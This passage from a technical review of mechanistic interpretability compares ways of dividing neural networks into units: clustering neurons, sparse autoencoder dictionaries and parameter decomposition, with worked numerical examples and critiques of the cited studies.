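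The second measure was coherence, the degree to which the neurons in a group respond to the same thing. For each group, the researchers generated an image that excited its neurons as strongly as possible. If the neurons respond to related features, a single image should excite all of them. Groups from clustering were usually more coherent by this test than random sets, but they were hardly ever specialised for particular classes. Ablating one rarely hurt some classes much more than others, compared with ablating a random set, and the network rarely classified the generated images with confidence.

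These groups therefore seem to share visual features without corresponding to categories such as "dog" or "truck". In the networks that added two digits, almost every first-layer group the researchers visualised responded mainly to one half of the image. These groups had a distinct function, but the task was designed to have one.

Duplicate neurons could produce some of these results, because neurons that do nearly the same thing will cluster together, respond to the same image and perhaps matter a lot as a set. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains everything. First, clustering by activity should pick up duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet the activity-based groups were not reliably more important or coherent. Second, VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates, still had important and coherent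 groups. Neither argument rests on a direct measurement of duplication, and a later study suggests that duplication deserves more attention.

### Similar inputs or similar effects

Two neurons can be alike because the same inputs activate them, or because they have the same effect on the output. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond to the left half of an image, and neurons 3 and 4 to the right half. Neurons 1 and 3 push the answer towards "cat", and neurons 2 and 4 push it towards "dog". Grouping the neurons by upstream information (what activates them) gives {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while grouping them by downstream information (how they affect the output) gives {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

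Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, examined how often this happens in practice. Their two upstream measures of similarity were how strongly two neurons' activations vary together across the dataset and how similarly the neurons react to small changes in the input. Their two downstream measures were how similarly small changes in each neuron affect the network's final layer, and a second derivative that captures how far the effect of one neuron on the network's error depends on the activity of the other. They used a raw and a normalised form of each measure, making eight in all. The normalised form divides out each neuron's scale, which avoids the rescaling problem.

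To turn similarities into groups, they maximised the modularity score *Q*, a standard measure from network science. For each group, let *e* be the share of all similarity that lies between members of the group, and let *s* be the share that belongs to its members in total, including their similarity to outsiders. Then

*Q* = (*e* − *s*²) for group 1 + (*e* − *s*²) for group 2 + …

The term *s*² is the share we would expect inside the group if the similarities were spread at random while each neuron kept its total. Putting all the neurons in one group gives *Q* = 1 − 1 = 0, so merging neurons into larger groups doesn't automatically raise *Q*, and the researcher doesn't have to fix the number of groups in advance.

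In the example, suppose similar pairs of neurons have similarity 1 and all other pairs have 0.1. Each neuron's similarities to the other three add up to 1.2, for a total of 4.8. With upstream similarities, {1, 2} and {3, 4} each have *e* = 2/4.8 = 0.42 and *s* = 0.5, giving *Q* = 0.33. With downstream similarities, the same groups each have *e* = 0.2/4.8 = 0.04, and *Q* falls to −0.42.

Lange and colleagues applied this to the hidden layers of 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. The upstream measures mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, and so did the downstream measures. But the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups, even in the same layer of the same network. This difference was also present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an easy task, so the difference could be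 smaller elsewhere. Still, grouping neurons by their activity probably finds neurons with similar inputs, and separate evidence is needed to show that they also work together on the output.

Dropout raised *Q* more than any other form of regularisation, while the number of groups hardly changed. The researchers had predicted that it would lower *Q* by spreading each function over many neurons. They think *Q* rose because dropout makes neurons into near-copies of one another, so that if training switches one off, another can supply the same information. They suggest that this may also be why dropout made networks more clusterable in the work of Filan and colleagues. If so, some of the most clusterable networks score highly because they contain groups of near-copies, which people don't usually call modules.

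### Changing the basis before clustering

All these methods group neurons. If the neurons are polysemantic, the methods may miss a clean division that grouping better-chosen directions could reveal. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find such directions before clustering. Their method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and so no superposition.

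The method first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest so that they vary equally. Then, working backwards from the output, it measures how each direction in a layer affects each direction in the next. It uses singular value decomposition of these measurements to rotate the layer again, aiming for each direction to affect as few directions in the next layer as possible. It also drops directions with almost no effect.

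The rotated linear network from the previous section shows why this might help. Its second map has rows (3, 4) and (−8, 6), so every hidden unit affects both outputs. The second rotation gives the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Along these directions, the hidden values (−5, 10) become (5, 10), and each value affects only one output, so the two separate channels are visible again.

The researchers then built a graph whose edges estimate how strongly each new direction influences each one in the next layer. They clustered the graph with the Leiden algorithm, a fast method for finding divisions with a high *Q*.

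This partly worked on small networks. A network trained on CIFAR-10 needed only 25 edges between each pair of layers to keep its accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Each layer also had one direction that separated animals from vehicles. When Bushnaq and colleagues set one such direction to the average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the direction to distinguish the two. The results were less clear for modular addition. The researchers hand-picked their clearest example from five networks and tuned a clustering setting for it. Its modules mostly matched the different frequencies that the network uses. The other networks divided less cleanly, and the researchers concluded that their clustering did not work reliably.

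They found no evidence of modularity in two language models, GPT-2 small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the model's error rose by a set amount, but PCA alone did nearly as well. Apart from a few directions that track a word's position in the text, the new directions were hard to interpret, and no easier than those from PCA. The researchers suspect that their assumption about the number of features is wrong for language models. The results show that a basis that separates the parts of a toy network can fail to do so in a language model, but one method's failure on two small models doesn't show that language models lack modules.

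### Modules of neurons and texts

Recent work on language models has gone back to neurons, but groups them by activity across a whole model. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) group neurons and texts at the same time. They start with a table that records how active each neuron (row) is on each text (column). They normalise each neuron's activity so that a neuron doesn't count for more just because its values are large. The task is to divide the neurons into *K* groups and the texts into *K* matching groups. Each module consists of a group of neurons and the texts on which they are especially active.

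The objective multiplies two quantities. The first is the average activity over all pairs of a neuron and a text in the same module. The second is a balance score, which prevents one huge module from swallowing nearly everything. If a module has *u* neurons and *t* texts, its size is *u* × *t*, and the balance score is the harmonic mean of the sizes:

balance = *K* / (1/size₁ + 1/size₂ + … + 1/size_K)

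With ten neurons and ten texts, two equal modules each have size 25, and their balance is 25. If one module has a single neuron and a single text, the sizes are 1 and 81, and the balance drops to about 2.

The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It goes through the neurons one at a time, moving each to whichever module gives the highest objective value, and then does the same for the texts. It repeats both passes until no neuron or text moves.

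Yu and colleagues tested this on three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 5, 10, 15 and 20 modules. Their algorithm beat five standard clustering methods on the objective every time. This is a weak test, because the other methods were not designed to maximise that objective. In a better test, they described each text by its average activity in each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from those averages. On the largest model with ten modules, one such classifier reached 75% accuracy, against 73% with the best alternative clustering. With five modules, the figures were 60% and 53%.

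The researchers then compared the results of dividing the 3-billion-parameter model into 10, 15 and 20 modules. Programming, mathematics and writing appeared in all three cases. Between 10 and 20 modules, a module for algorithmic programming was replaced by more specialised ones, including one for analysing and debugging code and another for software and systems programming. A general writing module was replaced by modules for creative, formal and professional writing. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that functions in the model form a hierarchy.

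That may be right, but the method would produce finer groups in any case, because it returns as many modules as requested and the balance score penalizes tiny ones. The names come from language models' summaries of the texts that activate each module most, and plausible descriptions are easy to produce even for arbitrary directions. The objective also doesn't show how many modules to use. On the largest model, its value falls from 64.6 million with 5 modules to 9.0 million with 20 because smaller modules have smaller balance scores, even though average activity within modules more than doubles. The classifier's accuracy is a slightly better guide. On that model, it rises from 75% with 10 modules to 82% with 15, and stays at 82% with 20.

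The word "decoupled" may also overstate how separate the modules are. Earlier work that started from predefined functions found heavily overlapping sets of neurons. Yu and colleagues avoid overlap by assigning each neuron to exactly one module, which they describe as a simplification that captures the neuron's main function. Neurons in these modules are much less active on other modules' texts, but this is the kind of upstream information that Lange and colleagues found to be a poor guide to how neurons affect the output. The main experiments do not include the obvious downstream test of ablating the programming module and checking whether the model can no longer program but still writes well.

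## Taking sparsely active directions as the units

The methods of the previous section grouped neurons or replaced them with at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. If a network stores more features than that, neither approach can give each feature its own unit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can, because its dictionary may contain many times more directions than the layer has dimensions. However, only a few of these directions should be active on any one input.

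### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher picks a place in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer, runs the model on a lot of text and records the activations there. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used eight billion activation vectors from an MLP with 512 neurons. The SAE processes each vector *x* in two steps.

The encoder computes how active each latent is. Latent *i* has a weight vector *wᵢ* and a constant *bᵢ*:

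*fᵢ* = ReLU(*wᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)

The decoder gives each latent a direction *dᵢ* and rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector *c*:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and *λ* sets how much error we accept for a sparser description. Every *dᵢ* must have length 1. Otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making the activations tiny and the directions long, the same rescaling that works on ReLU neurons.

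The three arrows at 120 degrees that stored three features in two dimensions form a small SAE if each arrow serves as both *wᵢ* and *dᵢ* and the constants are zero.

| Features present | *x* | Latents | *x̂* | Squared error | Loss if *λ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.10 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.35 |

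If we add a fourth latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) and have every latent compute ReLU(2*wᵢ* · *x* − 1), each of the two inputs activates exactly one latent, at strength 1, and the reconstruction is perfect. The loss on the second input drops to 0.10. But the fourth latent stands for a combination of two features, so units that we might not have wanted can lower the loss.

Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a rule for which latents stay active. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* most active latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does the same across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

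Transcoders use the same two steps as SAEs but have a different target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input activations, while a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A transcoder's latents therefore describe a step of computation rather than the activations at one point in the network. This makes transcoders convenient for tracing circuits. Researchers also compare transcoders with pieces of the weights, which describe the computation more directly.

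Both methods add assumptions to those any grouping needs. One is linear representation, which means that each feature is a direction, a stronger feature is a longer vector in that direction, and features combine by addition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case that fits this assumption poorly. When a cluster of latents in a GPT-2 dictionary reconstructs the activations for weekday names, the results form a cycle. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single direction can represent it, and an SAE has to cover the circle with several latents whose placement is partly arbitrary.

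The other assumption is that features are sparse, and that a description with few active latents is closer to the truth. Another reason Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple method is that a more powerful search might recover information from the activations that the model itself can't extract. An SAE's encoder is about as capable as one of the model's own MLP layers.

### Feature splitting

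Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same MLP. With 512 latents, a single latent covered base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. With 4,096 latents, three did: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. With 16,384 there were many more, a pattern they called feature splitting.

The finer latents carry some real information. For example, the one for digits makes the model predict a non-digit next, which is correct because the model's vocabulary merges neighbouring digits into a single token. Researchers would be unlikely to think of training a probe for this.

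Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return a summary of it. On this view, a dictionary's size mainly affects the level of detail. But in their own data, latents sometimes merged as well as split when the dictionary grew, so the larger dictionary was not simply a subdivision of the smaller one.

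### Are the latents complete and indivisible?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is no equally good alternative), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

The completeness test is called stitching. An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so we can copy a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one by adding its term. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the combined SAE is probably counting the same information twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

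Trying every combination would take too long, so latents were classified by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as novel if its similarity was below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

Researchers trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, doubling the dictionary each time from 768 latents to 98,304. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel compared with the smallest. Adding them to the smallest SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One of these latents is active on "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latent in the smaller dictionary is only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE.

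Leask and colleagues moved step by step from the SAE with 768 latents to the one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping in groups of reconstruction latents. Both kinds of step lowered the error on average in this sequence. In their appendix, however, swaps tested one at a time generally raised the error, though they almost always reduced the number of active latents. The evidence from novel latents is firmer. Across all eight SAEs, the error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, and every doubling in dictionary size reduced it further, so none of these dictionaries looks complete. Two SAEs for the larger model Gemma 2 2B gave similar results, but only after the researchers lowered the cut-off, which partly determines how many latents count as novel, from 0.7 to 0.4.

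Training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first tests whether the first SAE's latents can be broken down further. In one experiment, this meta-SAE approximated each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary using about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

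To check whether such examples were typical, they gave a language model descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that some latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents found in small ones.

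However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its breakdown of a typical latent leaves out much of that latent. A direction can also be a sum of others that the network never uses separately. Finding "scientist" inside "Einstein" therefore shows only that the latent's vector can be divided. Testing whether the model's computation uses the parts separately requires intervening on them.

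### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why a larger dictionary would contain combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and stores a blue square as the sum of a "blue" vector and a "square" vector. A dictionary could have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, with two active on each input. Or it could have nine, one per coloured shape, with one active. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, but sparsity favours the dictionary with nine latents because fewer are active on each input.

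In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) propose replacing sparsity with description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else. The sender transmits the state of the latents for every input and, once at the start, the decoder that turns those states back into activations. The better dictionary needs fewer bits in total for the same accuracy.

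If all nine pairs are equally likely, it takes log₂(9) = 3.17 bits to name one of them. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂(3) + log₂(3), which is also 3.17 bits. Both methods therefore use the same number of bits per input, but the six latents are preferable because their decoder has three fewer directions to store.

This result assumes a code that exploits the fact that exactly one colour and one shape are present. Ayonrinde and colleagues want each latent to be understandable without the others, so in their basic scheme each latent has its own code. A latent that is active with probability *p* then costs

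*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per input. Each of the six latents is active a third of the time, and each of the nine a ninth of the time.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Bits per input, joint code | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Bits per input, separate codes | 6 × 0.918 = 5.51 | 9 × 0.503 = 4.53 |
| Directions to store | 6 | 9 |

With separate codes, using nine latents saves about one bit per input. If each direction is stored as 768 numbers of 8 bits each, the three extra directions take 18,432 bits, so using nine latents shortens the total description only after about 19,000 inputs. The preferred units therefore depend on whether we count active latents or bits, which code we use, and how much data we describe, none of which is a fact about the network.

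Once we have fixed the code, the best choice of latents depends on the data. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. We can use one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average. If A and B are independent, it still needs slightly more bits per input, 0.954 against 0.938. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, it needs only 0.685, so a separate latent for the pair is worth having. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this toy problem to distinguish useful splitting from wasteful splitting.

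They also apply a rougher formula to GPT-2. If *L* of *D* latents are active and each strength takes *B* bits, describing an input takes at most about *L*(*B* + log₂ *D*) bits. With *B* = 7, an SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits, while sending the 768 raw activations needs 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 items needs about 2,006 bits by this formula (they give 13,993, apparently from multiplying *B* and log₂ *D* instead of adding them). This dictionary is as sparse as possible but explains nothing, because it only gives each text its own label.

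### Agreement between training runs

If the latents were the network's real parts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so they paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder vectors and pairing by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

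Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,072 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. After training nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, Paulo and Belrose still found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single run misses latents that people would find meaningful.

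Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It also depended on the kind of SAE. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents closely matched a latent in another of their SAEs of the same size, but those SAEs used the activity penalty instead of TopK. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with this penalty agree more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. But high agreement alone doesn't make latents correct, because a method with a strong bias will make the same mistake every time.

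In a larger follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all or almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with those above because this study compared only decoder directions and used a different model.

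Deleting stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset how much less often unstable latents are active. Unstable latents mostly track surface details of the text. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% of those for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are different axes for the same region of activation space, just as two different pairs of perpendicular axes can describe the same sheet of paper. In support of this, a classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, by their measure, unstable directions occupy around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones, and regions that large would overlap considerably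 by chance. If they are right, the reproducible unit in these cases is a subspace, and no single latent inside it is the correct one.

### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

Bricken and colleagues, like most researchers since, judged their SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and how easy their latents are to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether such measures can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

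They began with artificial data whose true directions they knew. Each data point was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained four kinds of SAE with exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. The other three kinds found almost none (BatchTopK found 3), yet still explained about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably the case in language models, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four explained about 71% of the variance, so comparing them on that measure would not have shown which had found the most true directions.

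The true directions in real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues deliberately restricted what some SAEs could learn from activations, mostly taken from Gemma 2 2B. They trained one version with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values, and another with the encoder's weight vectors frozen instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

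| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Targeted editing (BatchTopK) | 0.72 to 0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing score measures whether changing latents can make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in while still outputting French as the language spoken there. On automatic ratings of interpretability, soft-frozen BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.88 and fully trained ones 0.90. In a test of how well the best single latent detects a concept such as sentiment, BatchTopK SAEs scored 0.70 both with a frozen decoder and when fully trained, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

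The closest matches mostly come from the soft-frozen version, which could still learn quite a lot. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with some direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in 2,304 dimensions a random start is nearly perpendicular to any particular feature. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs, and they did not test transcoders. Still, an SAE's good score on these measures is weak evidence that it found the right units unless a version with restricted learning scores much lower.

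### The most active latents

Averages over a dictionary can also hide problems in the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, list five requirements for a dictionary of atomic units. It should have no duplicates, cover all the concepts, give each latent a single concept, contain no latent that never activates, and use few latents per input. To apply even this list, we must first decide how finely to divide concepts, because that determines whether a latent represents one concept or two.

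They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and ranked the latents in each by dominance, the average share of total activity that a latent contributes. Activity is very uneven across latents. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of latents account for 7.8% of total activity.

In a test of whether each latent has one meaning, a language model received a description of the latent and three texts on which it was weakly, moderately and strongly active, and had to order the texts by how active the latent was. The model got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest (guessing gives 17%). The difference is small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was not statistically significant for two of the seven kinds, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs.

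In the median SAE, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many partners with nearly the same decoder direction as the average active latent did. In one SAE, a latent for "the" was active 316 times and a latent for possessives such as "whose" was active 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. Yet their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations changed its predictions in much the same way. The two latents are therefore close to a single unit in their effects, even though they respond to mostly different inputs. Lange and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between inputs and effects when they clustered neurons.

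### Using a dictionary that isn't canonical

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features the model really uses. This is a reasonable defence for many purposes. Someone who wants to detect base64 or steer a model away from a topic only needs a latent that does the job, which an experiment can confirm, even if another seed would have produced a different latent. The dependence on the seed is a problem for more ambitious uses. Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and so establish, for example, that it will never lie, but showing that something is absent requires a complete list.

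Leask and colleagues advise researchers to train SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that works best for the task. They admit that their methods don't predict the best size. When they used a single latent to detect known properties of texts, such as the sentiment of a review, the best size varied from dataset to dataset. When they ablated latents to remove one concept while leaving others intact, larger SAEs tended to do worse, though not with every increase in size.

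Larger dictionaries also tend to have less reliable latents. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activate a latent, asked a language model to write similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity, the share of new texts that activated it. A latent for watermelons, for example, should be active on new sentences about watermelons. Across seven kinds of SAE, average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, up to a million latents. In one SAE of that size, 82 of 1,347 latents with excellent interpretability scores were active on at most half of the new texts. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of latents at that size, many because they were too rare to test, so the figures describe the more common ones. Someone who wants to detect every harmful request may therefore do better with a small dictionary and broad latents, while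 someone studying how a model distinguishes kinds of base64 needs a large one.

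## Splitting the weights into components

A dictionary of latents describes activations, which are the results of a network's computation, rather than the weights that do the computing. A transcoder comes closer to describing the weights, but it predicts an MLP's output with weights of its own. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an explanation based on a substitute network doesn't show which of the original weights to change if we want to change a behaviour, and that it may fail on a different kind of text.

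Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. We can write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, which is a vector in parameter space. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components add up to the network's weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but they form a single vector in parameter space. Removing that vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

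### What a component has to satisfy

Countless sets of vectors add up to the same weights. We could make each neuron's weights a component, which would be perfectly accurate, but the description would be long and many of its parts would be polysemantic. We could also call the whole network one component. To exclude such answers, Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
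- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- We can remove the unneeded ones in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it contains as little computational machinery as possible.

The three arrows at 120 degrees from the discussion of superposition show how a division can meet all four. The matrix that stores three features in two dimensions splits into three pieces, one per feature:

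| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.87, −0.87 |
| Piece 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Piece 2 | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0.87, 0 |
| Piece 3 | 0, 0, −0.5 | 0, 0, −0.87 |

If only the first feature is present, the input is (1, 0, 0) and the matrix turns it into (1, 0). The nonzero numbers in pieces 2 and 3 multiply only zeros, so we can remove either piece, both, or half of one and still get (1, 0).

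Each piece has rank one, which means it is a column of numbers *u* times a row of numbers *v*. Given an input *x*, the piece computes the number *v* · *x* and outputs *u* multiplied by that number. So *v* is the direction it reads from and *u* is the direction it writes to. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, would give at most two pieces here because the matrix has only two rows. Parameter decomposition allows more, so it can give each feature its own piece even when features are in superposition.

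Splitting the weights this way assumes that a network uses only some of its parts on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues make this assumption, arguing that otherwise the network couldn't be divided into separate working parts at all.

### The attribution-based version

The first method, which Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, is Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It starts with a set of candidate components, each as large as the whole network, and improves them by repeating these steps on batches of inputs:

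1. Estimate how much each component matters for the output, using gradients (the rate at which the output changes as the weights change slightly).
2. Add up only the *k* components that matter most, and run the network with the resulting weights.
3. Adjust the components so that this reduced network gives the same output as the original, the full set adds up to the original weights, and the active components have low rank.

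APD recovered the expected parts of three toy networks: the toy model of superposition, one that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and one that did the same with its neurons spread over two layers.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition was hard to scale. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that a hundred components take a hundred times the memory of the network. The researcher also has to choose *k*, the expected number of active components, which nobody knows for a real model. The method uses gradients to estimate each component's importance, and gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a component is removed.

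### Random removal

The stochastic version (SPD), from June 2025, replaces the large components with subcomponents, rank-one pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. It also replaces *k* with a small trained function that predicts each subcomponent's causal importance *g*, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. An importance of 0 means that we can remove any fraction of the subcomponent without changing the output, and 1 means that we can't remove any of it.

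To test these predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask *m*, where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

The mask takes a random value between *g* and 1, so a piece with *g* = 1 stays whole, while a piece with *g* = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training makes the randomly masked network reproduce the original's output and penalises high importances. If the function predicts 0 for a piece that the output depends on, random masking spoils the output, and if it predicts 1 for every piece, the penalty is at its maximum.

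Bushnaq and colleagues first tried this on the toy model that stores five features in two dimensions. They allowed 20 subcomponents. Five matched the five feature directions almost perfectly, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The lengths of those five were within about 1% of the correct lengths, whereas APD's components were about 10% too short.

They then inserted a matrix in the middle of the network that passes the two stored numbers on unchanged. A transcoder with more latents could split even this trivial step into more specialised steps, as in the feature splitting seen in SAEs. The stochastic method again had 20 subcomponents available for the new matrix and used two, the fewest rank-one matrices that can sum to it. APD failed to find the right parts of this network.

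The results were less clear for the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both methods divided its input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. For the output matrix, APD found roughly 100 components, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were important together and so seemed to form a single part. The researchers had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect. They prefer SPD's answer because its pieces reproduce the network's computation more closely, and they attribute APD's to a bad choice of *k*. That explanation is plausible, but the two methods have the same aims and still disagreed about a network built to have a known answer.

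SPD's decomposition also depends on how heavily it penalises importance. With a low penalty, a single feature made many pieces of the input matrix important. With a high penalty, the output matrix broke into about one piece per feature, much as it had under APD, but importances fell far below 1 and the masked network reproduced the original badly, which was a warning sign.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that later researchers used the stochastic method to find induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence) in a small transformer trained on a toy version of that task, and also applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. A related method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, uses gradients instead of ablations to search for directions in parameter space.

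### Why the combinations matter

Removing all the supposedly unneeded components at once can leave the output unchanged even when some of them matter, because their effects can cancel. Suppose that on some input component A adds 5 to the output, component B subtracts 5, and the rest of the network contributes 2. The output is 2 with both components or with neither, but removing only one would change it.

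| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A | −3 |
| B | 7 |
| Half of A | −0.5 |

If we test only removing both components together, neither seems to matter. Testing every combination shows that the output depends on both, so both count as causally important on this input.

Without the stricter test, it is easy to construct a worthless decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate component for every training input, chosen to give the right output for that input by itself. A final component, supposedly never needed, makes the components sum to the network's weights. This decomposition uses one component per input and reproduces every output perfectly when we remove the rest, but it is just a lookup table that we could build without examining how the network works. It fails when we leave some of the other components on, because they interfere.

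Something similar happened when the researchers decomposed a real language model. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with probability 0.547. When they removed the pieces that carry the second layer's attention output at the last position, the probability dropped to 0.015, so the model relies on those pieces. They then built a reduced circuit for this prediction and removed the same pieces from it. With every supposedly unimportant piece switched off, the probability stayed at about 1, as though the second layer's attention did nothing. With the supposedly unimportant pieces switched on in the most damaging combination the researchers could find, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the full model.

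The stricter requirement also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components explains an input about brackets and another explains an input about pronouns, a network containing both sets should give approximately the right output on both inputs. Otherwise we would have to work out a new explanation for every input.

### Searching for the worst combination

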